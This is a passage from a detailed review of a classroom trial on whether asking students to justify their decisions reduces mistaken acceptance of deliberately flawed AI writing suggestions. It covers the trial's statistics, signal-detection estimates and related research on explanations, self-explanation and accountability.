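Students in the selection-only group accepted an average of 2.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 1.6 in the justification group. Having to give reasons therefore prevented about one mistaken acceptance per student.

Counting both kinds of mistake, students made the right decision 58% of the time without the prompt and about 73% of the time with it. The selection-only group did only a little better than the 50% expected from flipping a coin, even though the students had just written the proposals themselves and knew what the assignment required.

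Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it does not show that writing reasons makes people more receptive to good advice. It is reassuring that acceptance did not fall, because in the meal experiment described earlier, cognitive forcing functions seemed to prevent some mistaken acceptances but cause some mistaken rejections.

### Which flaws did students catch more often?

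Tao and colleagues also compared the two groups on each suggestion separately, using chi-square tests. These tests measure how far the observed counts are from those expected if both groups accepted at the same rate. Each test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

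By that standard, the justification group accepted significantly less of every flawed suggestion. None of the four sound suggestions showed a significant difference.

However, running eight tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the prompt had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one came out significant would be about one in three. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each *p*-value here would have to be at or below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. The Holm method is less strict but protects equally well against false alarms. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

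| Flawed suggestion | Chi-square | *p* | Survives Bonferroni? | Survives Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented theory | 9.54 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong structure | 7.45 | 0.006 | Just misses | Yes |
| Irrelevant data source | 5.73 | 0.017 | No | No |
| Illogical interpretation | 4.93 | 0.026 | No | No |

The result for the wrong structure narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold. Its *p*-value appears to pass when rounded to 0.006, but a chi-square of 7.45 corresponds to about 0.0063, which is slightly too high. The result passes under the Holm method, where the threshold at that step is 0.0071.

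The evidence is therefore good for two of the flaws taken individually and weaker for the other two, the irrelevant data source and the illogical interpretation. The prompt may still have worked on those two, since each test uses only one decision from each of 129 students, which isn't many for detecting a moderate effect. The acceptance rate fell for all four flaws, and a single test on all the decisions is more useful because it can show whether acceptance fell more for flawed suggestions as a whole than for sound ones.

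### A model of all 1,032 decisions

The 129 students made eight decisions each, or 1,032 in total. These decisions are not independent, because some students accept nearly everything and others are more selective. Tao and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that predicts yes-or-no decisions and accounts for several coming from the same person.

The model works in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of acceptance. A log odds of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance. Positive numbers mean a higher chance and negative numbers a lower one. With the trial's estimates filled in, the model is:

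log odds of acceptance = 1.927 + 0.399*J* − 1.064*Q* − 1.713*JQ* + *student* + *suggestion*

Here *J* is 1 if the student had to give reasons and 0 if not, and *Q* is 1 if the suggestion was flawed and 0 if it was sound. The last two terms are random effects. One adjusts the log odds for how readily the student accepts suggestions, and the other for how popular the suggestion is. Setting both to zero gives predictions for a typical student facing a typical suggestion.

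The product *JQ* is 1 only when a student who must give reasons looks at a flawed suggestion, so the last coefficient applies only in that case. Each of the four predictions is the sum of the coefficients that apply.

| Typical student | Sum | Log odds | Odds | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-only, sound | 1.927 | 1.927 | 6.87 | 87% |
| Selection-only, flawed | 1.927 − 1.064 | 0.863 | 2.37 | 70% |
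| Justification, sound | 1.927 + 0.399 | 2.326 | 10.24 | 91% |
| Justification, flawed | 1.927 + 0.399 − 1.064 − 1.713 | −0.451 | 0.64 | 39% |

The coefficient of 0.399 is the prompt's effect on sound suggestions only, not its overall effect. It corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0.399), or 1.49, so the estimated odds of accepting a sound suggestion were 1.49 times as high with the prompt. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.74 to 3.01. For a typical student, this means the prompt could change acceptance of sound suggestions from 87% to anywhere between about 84% and 95%. The trial can't rule out that the prompt causes a few mistaken rejections, but it makes a large number unlikely.

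For flawed suggestions, the effect of the prompt is the sum of two coefficients, 0.399 and −1.713, which gives an odds ratio of exp(−1.314), or 0.269. The odds that a typical student accepts a flawed suggestion are thus about 73% lower when they have to give a reason. The predicted chance of acceptance falls by a little under half, from 70% to 39%.

The remaining coefficient, −1.713, is the interaction. It tests whether the prompt affected flawed and sound suggestions differently, which the separate tests could not do. Its exponential, 0.180, is the odds ratio for flawed suggestions (0.269) divided by the odds ratio for sound ones (1.49). If the prompt had only made students less likely to accept suggestions in general, lowering the odds by the same factor for both kinds, the ratio would have been 1. The confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.36, and the *p*-value is below 0.001.

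The same number also measures how much more sharply the justification group distinguished flawed suggestions from sound ones. The odds of accepting a flawed suggestion were about a third (0.345) of the odds of accepting a sound one in the selection-only group, and about a sixteenth (0.345 × 0.180 = 0.062) in the justification group.

Tao and colleagues checked this result with a more flexible model that let students differ both in how readily they accepted suggestions overall and in how much they favored sound suggestions over flawed ones. The interaction ratio became 0.138, and the estimate was less precise but still had a *p*-value below 0.001. The finding therefore doesn't depend on assuming that all students in a group were equally discerning.

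The trial included only four types of flaw, a weakness that neither model can correct. The main model allows for some suggestions being more popular than others, but it assumes that the prompt has the same effect on every type of flawed suggestion. The narrow confidence interval therefore applies to how other students might respond to similar flaws. It is much weaker evidence of how people would respond to a different kind of error, such as a wrong number in a table.

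### Why the model gives 70% when the students accepted 65%

The model's predictions for a typical student differ slightly from the acceptance rates that Tao and colleagues observed. The model predicts that a typical student in the selection-only group accepts 70% of flawed suggestions, but the group actually accepted 65%. The odds ratio for flawed suggestions is about 0.37 when calculated directly from the observed rates of 65% and 41%, which is a smaller effect than the model's 0.269.

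Neither figure is wrong, because they make different comparisons. Sanagou, Wolfe and colleagues (2012) explain the distinction in *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery*, a tutorial that applies the same kind of model to patients in different hospitals. A model with random effects compares two hospitals with the same underlying death rate or, here, two students who are equally inclined to accept things. A population average mixes people with very different inclinations. Odds ratios from the random-effects model are usually further from 1.

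If a student would accept almost anything or almost nothing, even a large change in their odds of accepting barely moves their acceptance rate, because that rate is already close to 100% or 0%. Including such students makes the average effect on acceptance rates smaller.

*Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* discusses a formula that approximately converts between the two by dividing each log odds by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ² measures how much students vary. Tao and colleagues estimated σ² at 1.653, so the divisor is about 1.25. The four predictions then become 82% for sound suggestions and 67% for flawed ones in the selection-only group, and 86% and 41% in the justification group. All four are within two percentage points of the observed rates, which suggests that the model describes the data well.

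The observed fall from 65% to 41% is more useful than the odds ratio of 0.269 for deciding whether to use a justification prompt with a whole class, because the odds ratio is closer to the effect on one student with average inclinations.

The variance also shows how much students differed from one another. Sanagou and colleagues recommend converting it into a median odds ratio. For two random students from the same group who see the same suggestion, the higher odds of acceptance divided by the lower has a median of about 3.4. In the tutorial's data, on deaths after heart surgery in 18 Australian hospitals, the equivalent figure was only 1.2. The prompt reduced a typical student's odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by a factor of about 3.7, so its effect was about as large as the median difference between two students in the same group. That is a substantial effect, but many students who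 had to give reasons were still more accepting than many who did not.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, and bias (*c*) measures how readily they accept suggestions in general. Tao and colleagues did not calculate either, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from their average acceptance rates.

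| | Sound accepted (H) | Flawed accepted (F) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 | −0.63 |
| Justification | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

Sensitivity rose to more than two and a half times its original level. Bias moved a little closer to zero, so students who gave reasons were somewhat less inclined to accept suggestions in general but still leaned towards acceptance.

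With the prompt, students accepted 41% of flawed suggestions and 86% of sound ones. If the prompt had only made them more suspicious, leaving their *d′* at 0.49, reducing acceptance of flawed suggestions to 41% would also have reduced acceptance of sound ones to about 60%.

The calculation also shows that the students' bias towards acceptance did them little harm. Berger and colleagues show with a similar model that the best bias depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. When half of the suggestions are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a bias of zero gives the most correct decisions. With no bias and the same sensitivity, the selection-only group would have been right about 60% of the time instead of 58%, and the justification group about 74% instead of 73%. Telling these students to be more skeptical would hardly have helped, because their problem was telling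 flawed suggestions from sound ones. Some bias towards acceptance is sensible with ordinary AI output, which contains fewer serious flaws.

These values of *d′* are approximate and probably a little low, because they treat each group as a single person, and pooling people with different biases tends to hide some of their ability to discriminate. The model's predictions for a typical student give a *d′* of 0.61 without the prompt and 1.63 with it. Averaging *d′* across individual students would not work well, since each student judged only four suggestions of each kind. A student who accepted all four sound suggestions has a hit rate of 100%, for which the formula gives infinity.

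Close comparisons with other experiments would also be unwise. The selection-only group's 0.49 is close to the figure of about 0.4 for Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, but theirs covers only cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI, and the students had no earlier answer. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing raised *d′* from about 0.2 to about 0.5, a smaller gain than in the writing trial. Writing a reason may work better than waiting or committing to an answer first, but the larger gain could just as easily reflect the difference between judging suggestions on one's own essay and estimating carbohydrates from a photograph.

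### Separate decisions were not enough

Some students accepted all eight suggestions, including the four flawed ones.

| | Students who accepted everything |
|---|---|
| Batch | 20 of 62 (32.3%) |
| Selection-only | 20 of 65 (30.8%) |
| Justification | 10 of 64 (15.6%) |

Almost the same share of students accepted everything when they had to click "accept" eight times as when they could do it with one choice. These students also decided faster than their classmates. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to help, reasoning that if people accept everything because a button makes it convenient, removing the button should make them choose. They conclude that adding steps to an interface does not by itself make people deliberate, and that the benefit came from asking for reasons.

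The data fit the first part of this conclusion, but the evidence is weak. With only 62 and 65 students in the two groups, the true effect of separate decisions on the share of students who accepted everything could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 15. That range includes a benefit as large as the one written reasons seemed to bring. Separate decisions might also have led students who didn't accept everything to choose more carefully, but the software error makes this impossible to check. As for the second part, the trial cannot show that the reasoning itself helped, because students who wrote reasons also spent longer on their decisions, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong.

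The fall in wholesale acceptance from 30.8% to 15.6% is uncertain too. Tao and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That figure matches a chi-square test with a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious in small samples. Without the correction, the same counts give about 0.042, below the threshold. The comparison between the justification group and the batch group gave 0.050. These values are too close together to treat one as a finding and another as a failure. Written reasons probably halved the share of students who accepted everything, but the data are also compatible with a very small reduction or a much larger one.

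The improvement came only partly from fewer students accepting everything. Among students who did not accept all eight suggestions, the average rates imply that those in the selection-only group accepted about half of the flawed suggestions and about 73% of the sound ones. Those in the justification group accepted about 30% of the flawed suggestions and 83% of the sound ones. These students are not strictly comparable across groups, because the prompt probably affected who was among them. If it made some careless students moderately careful, their inclusion would have worsened the justification group's rates, so the gap may understate how much the prompt helped students who were already making choices.

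## Why did students who gave reasons still accept flawed suggestions?

The 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, or about 105 of 256. Tao and colleagues read the reasons and found that many of those for accepting were too vague or general to have exposed the flaw. The reasons for rejecting were often little better, and many students rejected an invented theory without mentioning that it was invented.

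### How the researchers read the reasons

Tao and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read text repeatedly and group what they find into themes. The first author summarized each reason in a note, then compared it with the student's draft and the AI's suggestion, which helped when a reason was only two or three words long. The first author merged similar labels into one theme, such as rejections of material outside the project's scope and rejections of material unrelated to its topic. A reason could belong to several themes, so the theme counts don't add up to the number of students.

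These counts depend heavily on the first author's interpretation. The co-authors questioned and helped refine the themes, but they did not code the reasons independently, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The method treats themes as interpretations, and such agreement is not a goal. It is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of reasons people give, but small differences between the counts mean very little. The first author also knew where the flaws were, and could have credited students with noticing something they never mentioned. To guard against this, the first author read the reasons without the suggestions at first, and later checked that the students' words supported each interpretation.

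The analysis covers only flawed suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion is helpful depends partly on what the writer wants. It is therefore unclear whether students gave equally vague reasons when they were right to accept a suggestion. If they did, a vague reason is only weak evidence that the student accepted a suggestion by mistake.

The reason a student writes down may also not be why they accepted the suggestion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, 20 times each. Four of those times, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their pick. In 91% of these cases they didn't point out the swap, and their justifications were as long as those for their real choices and took about as much time to write. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called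 the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Some of Wu's participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and they had less at stake than students revising their own proposals. Still, people can evidently write a plausible reason for a decision they never made. The students' reasons show how they could justify a decision, which may differ from why they made it.

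### Three kinds of weak reason

The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Fifteen students gave such reasons for accepting the illogical interpretation, and ten did so for the irrelevant data source. These phrases would fit almost any suggestion, so a student could write them without examining the one in question.

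The ten students who accepted every suggestion seem to have put little thought into their decisions. Their reasons were typically short and superficial, and some of them repeated the same reason for several suggestions. Students had only been asked for a brief reason, so some short answers may conceal careful thought, but that is less likely for these ten because they worked so quickly. They took a median of about two minutes over all eight decisions, or 15 seconds per suggestion, including the time to read it and type a reason. Each of them accepted all four flawed suggestions, so together they made 40 of the roughly 105 mistaken acceptances. Lack of effort may therefore explain more than a third of the mistakes made by students who gave reasons.

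Other students applied a general rule without checking whether it fit the case. One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Ten thought more data or a broader scope would strengthen their analysis, although the suggested source was unrelated to their question. A student who accepted the illogical interpretation wrote "Yes, statistical differences should be looked at", which is true but doesn't address the wrong conclusion the AI drew from them.

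These students had at least noticed what kind of suggestion they were reading, and their rules were sensible, since proposals usually benefit from more evidence. But each flawed suggestion had a sound counterpart on the same topic, so a rule about the topic applied equally to both. For example, "add theory" was as much a reason to accept the invented theory as the real one.

A third group repeated the benefit that the AI had promised, most often when it suggested putting the hypothesis after a long background section. Seven students accepted that suggestion for reasons that, according to Tao and colleagues, echoed the AI's rationale about "improving flow, readability, or structure". Those reasons don't show whether the structure suited a short proposal.

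### When the AI supplies the reason

When a suggestion comes with a rationale, the user can repeat that rationale in the box. Several experiments have tested whether such rationales make people more likely to follow bad advice, but none required participants to write down their own reasons.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw a neutral, persuasive or extreme one. For the extreme explanations, the researchers had asked the model to use propaganda and logical fallacies.

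People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. They also followed it more often when the explanation was persuasive, but that increase was not statistically significant. Extreme explanations seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

People's accuracy barely changed, even though following an AI that is usually right should have improved it. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason and found that much of the added reliance appeared to come from trials where the AI was wrong. They had not planned this analysis and report no significance test for it, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a proper test.

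Other experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge, with GPT-4's help, whether tutors had praised students effectively. Written reasoning from GPT-4 made people more likely to accept its wrong verdicts and less likely to reject its right ones. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response had no significant effect on mistaken acceptance.

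In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), natural-language explanations made no significant difference to overreliance, even though people said they used them. Some participants caught errors by comparing the explanations with the evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed presentations of the AI's advice led people to follow correct advice more often but didn't detectably change how often they overrode wrong advice.

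Explanations from an AI therefore don't always increase mistaken acceptance, but they didn't clearly help people tell right advice from wrong in any of these four experiments. An eye-tracking experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one reason. Explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were meant to be judging. Acceptance rates did not change significantly, but people seemed to treat the explanations as reassurance instead of something to check. A student who copies an AI's rationale into a justification may likewise never look back at her own draft.

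### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

The trial counts every rejection of a flawed suggestion as correct, whatever the student's reason. For the invented theory, this is generous. Twenty-four students rejected it because it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Only 14 students, 22% of those who had to give reasons, recorded a doubt about whether the theory or its references were true.

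More students may have had doubts than wrote them down, since a student with one good reason to reject a suggestion didn't need to give a second. GPT-4.1 could also follow its instructions by misapplying a real theory instead of inventing one. In that case "it doesn't fit" is a fair diagnosis, although the references were still fictitious.

Even so, a student who asks only whether a theory fits her argument is relying on luck. The table shows what happens if she accepts theories that seem to support her argument and rejects the rest.

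| | Seems to support her argument | Seems to contradict her argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Real theory** | Correct acceptance | Possible mistaken rejection |
| **Invented theory** | Mistaken acceptance | Correct rejection |

She avoided the invented theory because it happened to disagree with her, but one that agreed with her would have passed the same test. This seems to have happened in the trial, where five students accepted the theory because they thought it fitted or contributed to their argument. Someone who asks a chatbot to support a hypothesis will probably get theories that appear to support it, so the test is likely to fail in that situation.

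The same habit can lead students to reject good advice. Tao and colleagues worry that some students think academic writing should avoid counterarguments, even though addressing opposing evidence usually makes an argument stronger. These students would also reject a real theory that raised a serious objection.

Fok and Weld make a related distinction between judging reliance on AI by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. Accepting AI advice is appropriate by outcome if the advice turns out to be correct, and by strategy if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. They object to judging by outcome because nobody knows the outcome when deciding whether to accept the advice. The trial's acceptance rates are based on outcomes, so they measure how often students avoided these particular flaws, but not how many students had a method that would work on the next one.

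Of the four flawed suggestions, the invented theory also produced the clearest difference between the justification and selection-only groups. The prompt may therefore have prevented many mistaken acceptances by getting students to compare the suggestion with their own argument, without getting them to check whether it was true. But the selection-only group wrote no reasons, so we can't tell how its members decided.

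Students did much better at explaining what was wrong with the illogical interpretation. Twenty-two identified the logical flaw, while eight called the suggestion unnecessary and two said it didn't fit. Interpreting results is part of a data science course, and students could find this flaw by reasoning alone, whereas recognizing the invented theory took outside knowledge or a search.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. When they made a teaching chatbot less wordy, learners caught more errors involving logical fallacies but did not consult other sources more often.

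The word "unnecessary" is the hardest to interpret. One student reasoned that a national dataset might make the study more general but was too much for a short proposal. Others wrote only "I don't need it", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. If those students also accepted the sound suggestions, they were telling good from bad in some way they didn't explain, even though their answers seem to show little effort.

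### Looking it up, knowing better, or waiting

The 14 students who questioned the facts did so in three ways, which place different demands on a person.

Some students tried to verify the source. One reported that the theory "cannot be verified and the journal name itself sounds fabricated". Searching for a citation takes time but requires almost no knowledge of the subject, so a beginner can do it as well as an expert.

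Others compared the claim with what they already knew. One rejected it because "it contradicts established learning theory". This is much quicker, but it works only if the person knows the established theory and the invented claim conflicts with it. It can also lead people to reject a real but surprising finding.

A third approach was to withhold belief. One student was "not really sure if it is true" and wanted to read more before accepting. Students only need to notice the limits of their knowledge to do this. It prevents the mistake for the moment, but they still have to do the reading, and if they treated every unfamiliar theory this way, they would also delay accepting the real ones.

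### Does the prompt mainly help students who already know the subject?

Tao and colleagues infer that a justification prompt lets students use what they already know but does not provide knowledge they lack. If only students who already know the literature catch a fabricated citation, the prompt will mostly help well-prepared students and could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

The trial could not test this. It was anonymous and did not measure what students knew beforehand, so Tao and colleagues could not compare effects on stronger and weaker students. A future trial could put a short quiz at the start of the same anonymous survey. Their inference rests on the reasons a few students gave. Some of the 14 checked the source or withheld belief, and neither requires much knowledge of learning theory.

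However, beginners may not use those methods even when they can. In an earlier study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in the answers of a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 learners had an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error (Stevens Institute of Technology, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025).

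Some learners saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already believed. That does little to protect someone who knows nothing about the topic or misunderstands it. On practice problems, people who encountered the errors averaged 25 to 30% correct, compared with 60 to 66% for people who did not, and the drop was larger for those with less prior knowledge. This supports the concern about weaker students, but nobody in the study had to justify accepting an answer. Such a requirement might have led more of them to check the textbook.

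Medicine offers more direct evidence that knowledge can protect people from a tempting mistake. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) studied 91 hospital residents in Brazil. Availability bias is the tendency to favor whatever comes easily to mind, such as a disease one has just seen. The residents practiced telling apart diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhea. They listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis, then compared their answers with experts' answers. A week later, the researchers showed them a case of one disease, followed by similar-looking cases of other diseases.

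Residents who had practiced on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on these misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had practiced on other diseases. Both groups had done the same exercise in careful reasoning, so the difference probably came from what they had learned about particular diseases. Earlier courses that taught doctors about reasoning and its pitfalls had largely failed to reduce errors. But the extra knowledge didn't improve scores on cases without the misleading example, and the experiment involved no AI.

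Expertise does not guarantee good decisions about AI advice either. Chen and colleagues' experiment included 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site. When the AI gave no explanation, tutors accepted 66% of its wrong verdicts and the others accepted about 76%. But the tutors also rejected more of its correct verdicts, and were slightly less accurate overall. Without AI, they had been no more accurate than the others, so their training may have made them more confident in their judgment without improving it. A test of whether justification prompts help well-prepared people more would therefore need to measure what people know about the task itself, since their credentials may not reflect it.

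## Is it the reasoning that helps, or the delay and the hint that something is wrong?

Having to give reasons made students reason, but it also kept them on the task for longer and may have made them suspect that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit to asking for reasons, not to the extra clicks. But they concede that their trial tested the requirement as a whole and can't separate the effect of justifying a decision from the effect of the time and effort it takes.

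The reason such a check helps affects how it should be built. If the benefit comes from the extra time, a timer would be enough, and nobody would have to write an explanation. If it comes from the hint that something is wrong, a well-worded warning might be enough, at least until people got used to it. If it comes from accountability, somebody has to read the explanations.

### Five possible causes

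| Possible cause | How it would work | Flawed output | Sound output |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | People look for longer and notice more | Accepted less | Unchanged, or accepted more |
| A hint that something is wrong | The request makes people expect bad suggestions | Accepted less | Accepted less if people only grow wary, unchanged if they check more closely |
| Self-explanation | Putting a reason into words exposes the gaps in it | Accepted less | Unchanged, or accepted more |
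| Accountability | People expect a reader to judge their reasons | Accepted less, if the reader seems to want accuracy | Depends on what people think the reader wants |
| A higher price for each decision | Writing is a chore, so people choose whatever requires less of it | Accepted less, if only acceptances need a reason | Accepted less, for the same cause |

In the trial, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell by 24 percentage points, while acceptance of sound ones rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. More time, closer checking and self-explanation would each produce this pattern, so the acceptance rates alone don't show which one caused it.

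They do count against the idea that requiring a reason helped by making suggestions more work to accept. Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so rejecting it saved them no work. Rejections might still have been easier to justify, since "not necessary" fits almost anything. But then students should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions, and they didn't.

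### Did students just take more time?

Tao and colleagues recorded how long students took to make all eight decisions. The table gives the median time in each group for students who accepted everything and for those who did not.

| | Accepted everything | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-only | 53.3 seconds | 120.5 seconds |
| Justification | 122.6 seconds | 296.6 seconds |

Students who gave reasons but accepted every suggestion took about two minutes, as did students who gave no reasons but rejected at least one. Two minutes was evidently not enough to make a student selective, which is some evidence that time alone doesn't explain the result.

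This comparison is not strong evidence, because neither set of students was chosen at random. One consists of the ten least selective students in the justification group, and the other leaves out the 20 least selective students in the selection-only group. The two sets would probably have behaved differently even with the same interface. Students who gave reasons also spent some of the two minutes typing, so they may have had less time to read and think than students who only had to click.

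Within each group, students who accepted everything took less than half as long as the others. The extra time may have helped the others notice flaws, or careful students may take longer and also choose better. The fastest students spent 53 seconds on eight suggestions, which is under seven seconds per suggestion. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read fewer than 30 words, so some of them may not have read the suggestions to the end.

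Adjusting statistically for decision time would not show whether the reasoning helps apart from the delay. The prompt to explain slows decisions, so a student who took two minutes with it was hurrying compared with one who took two minutes without it. Comparing students who took equally long would therefore pit careless students who saw the prompt against careful students who didn't.

Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took about 176 seconds longer, or 22 seconds per suggestion. At 40 words a minute, a ten-word reason takes 15 seconds to type, so typing could account for much of the delay, leaving little extra time for studying the suggestions. But people can think while they type, and a few seconds may be enough to notice that a data source is irrelevant to their question.

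The delay probably accounts for some of the benefit. In the meal experiment described earlier, designs that included a 30-second wait reduced mistaken acceptances even though participants didn't have to give a reason.

### Did the prompt give the game away?

Students in both groups saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but only the justification group had to explain their reasoning for each of the eight suggestions. In conversation, asking "why do you think so?" often implies doubt, so these students may have taken the request as a sign that something was wrong.

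Tao and colleagues reply that the prompt didn't reduce acceptance of sound suggestions, and that students distinguished good suggestions from bad ones instead of rejecting more overall. This is a good argument against the idea that the prompt only made students warier of every suggestion. If it had, their acceptance of sound suggestions should have fallen from 81% to about 60%, by the calculation given earlier, but it rose to 86%.

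But a hint can also prompt people to check the suggestions, not just make them wary. Suppose a teacher tells a student that some of the eight suggestions are bad. Without writing any explanation, the student might go back over the list, notice that two suggestions recommend different theories, and search for the journals they cite. She would then reject more of the flawed suggestions and keep the sound ones, which is what happened in the trial.

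That sort of search was unusually rewarding in the trial because half of the suggestions were flawed, and each flawed one appeared on the same page as a sound one on the same topic. A student who spotted one absurd suggestion had good reason to distrust the others. With ordinary AI output, a student who looked for serious flaws would often find none and would probably stop looking after a while.

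The students' reasons are slight evidence against the idea that the prompt worked as a hint. If it had made them suspect that the AI was making things up, more of them should have questioned the invented theory, but only 14 of the 64 recorded any doubt about whether it was true. Most objections were that a suggestion didn't fit or wasn't needed. However, students might have taken the prompt as a vaguer hint that some suggestions were unsuitable, which would explain the objections about fit.

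Fazio's headline experiment comes closer to holding the hint constant. Fazio told everyone, in both rounds, that some of the headlines were false. People who had to explain how they knew whether a headline was true or false still became less willing to share the false ones, so the explanation task had an effect beyond that of the announcement. Fazio suggests that the task may have led people to consult what they already knew, slowed them down, or made them care more about accuracy than entertainment, and calls for experiments to separate the three. None of these has to involve a hint, but the task also made people consider whether the headline was true, which the control group never had to do.

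A general warning seems to achieve little by itself. In the cockpit simulator, putting the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect, and the selection-only group still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions after seeing the note about mistakes. A more pointed warning, such as "several of these suggestions contain serious errors", might work much better, but no group in the trial received one.

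### What explaining does for learning

Tao and colleagues designed their prompt partly to encourage self-explanation, or putting what one understands into one's own words. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) studied how eight students learned mechanics from a physics textbook. The students read three worked examples and, after each line, could explain to themselves what they understood.

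In one example, a block hangs from strings that meet at a knot. The textbook tells the reader to treat the knot as "the body" but does not explain why. A student can follow every line without asking why and still be unable to solve a slightly different problem. By stopping to ask, the student can work out that the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must cancel out, and that the equations come from this.

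The four students who did best on the later problems got 82% correct and had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four. The better students were also more accurate at recognizing when they had failed to understand something. This part of the theory matters most for AI suggestions, because someone who tries and fails to explain why a suggestion is good learns that she doesn't know whether it is.

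The study that gave the technique its name was small and observational, so able students may simply explain more. They also spent longer on the examples, 13 minutes against 7, according to *Chi et al*, Matuschak's reading notes on the paper. The study therefore can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of spending more time.

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested whether merely prompting people to explain what they read would help them learn. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each sentence of a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice. The prompted students learned more. The second reading was meant to make the time roughly equal, but the prompted students still took almost twice as long, about an hour more.

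A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons of this kind, with 5,917 learners. Learners who were prompted or instructed to self-explain did better by an average of *g* = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.55 means the average learner with a prompt did better than about 71% of learners without one.

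Some of that benefit may come from extra time. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, groups studies by how long participants took. The average effect was 0.72 in the 16 studies where the explainers took longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. The difference was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few studies, and 47 others didn't report times. Still, an effect of 0.41 with equal time suggests that the benefit of explaining doesn't come only from spending longer on the task.

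The effect depended more clearly on what the comparison group did. It was 0.67 when that group received nothing extra, but only 0.30 when it used another study technique. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from doing something active with the material, and explaining may be one way to do that. The prompts most similar to the writing trial's asked learners to justify a choice or decision, and the effect in those 20 studies was 0.42.

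These studies measured what people had learned, usually from material that was meant to be correct, and not whether they rejected bad advice. They make it plausible that explaining helped the students in the writing trial, but they can't show that it did.

If self-explanation was the cause, students who explained more should have made better decisions. The trial's results fit this loosely, since many of the reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were vague. But careful students would probably write better reasons and make better choices even if the writing didn't help them. The trial also asked for a decision and a reason together, so a student could click "accept" first and then think of a reason, which would affect the decision only if the student went back and changed it.

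### Answering to a reader

Having to write a reason can also make people more careful because they expect someone to read it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they will answer to an audience before they form an opinion, and they must not know what that audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

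Without these conditions, people may choose an easier response. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model which predicts that people who know the audience's views will simply shift towards them, and that people who have already committed themselves will focus on defending what they did. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

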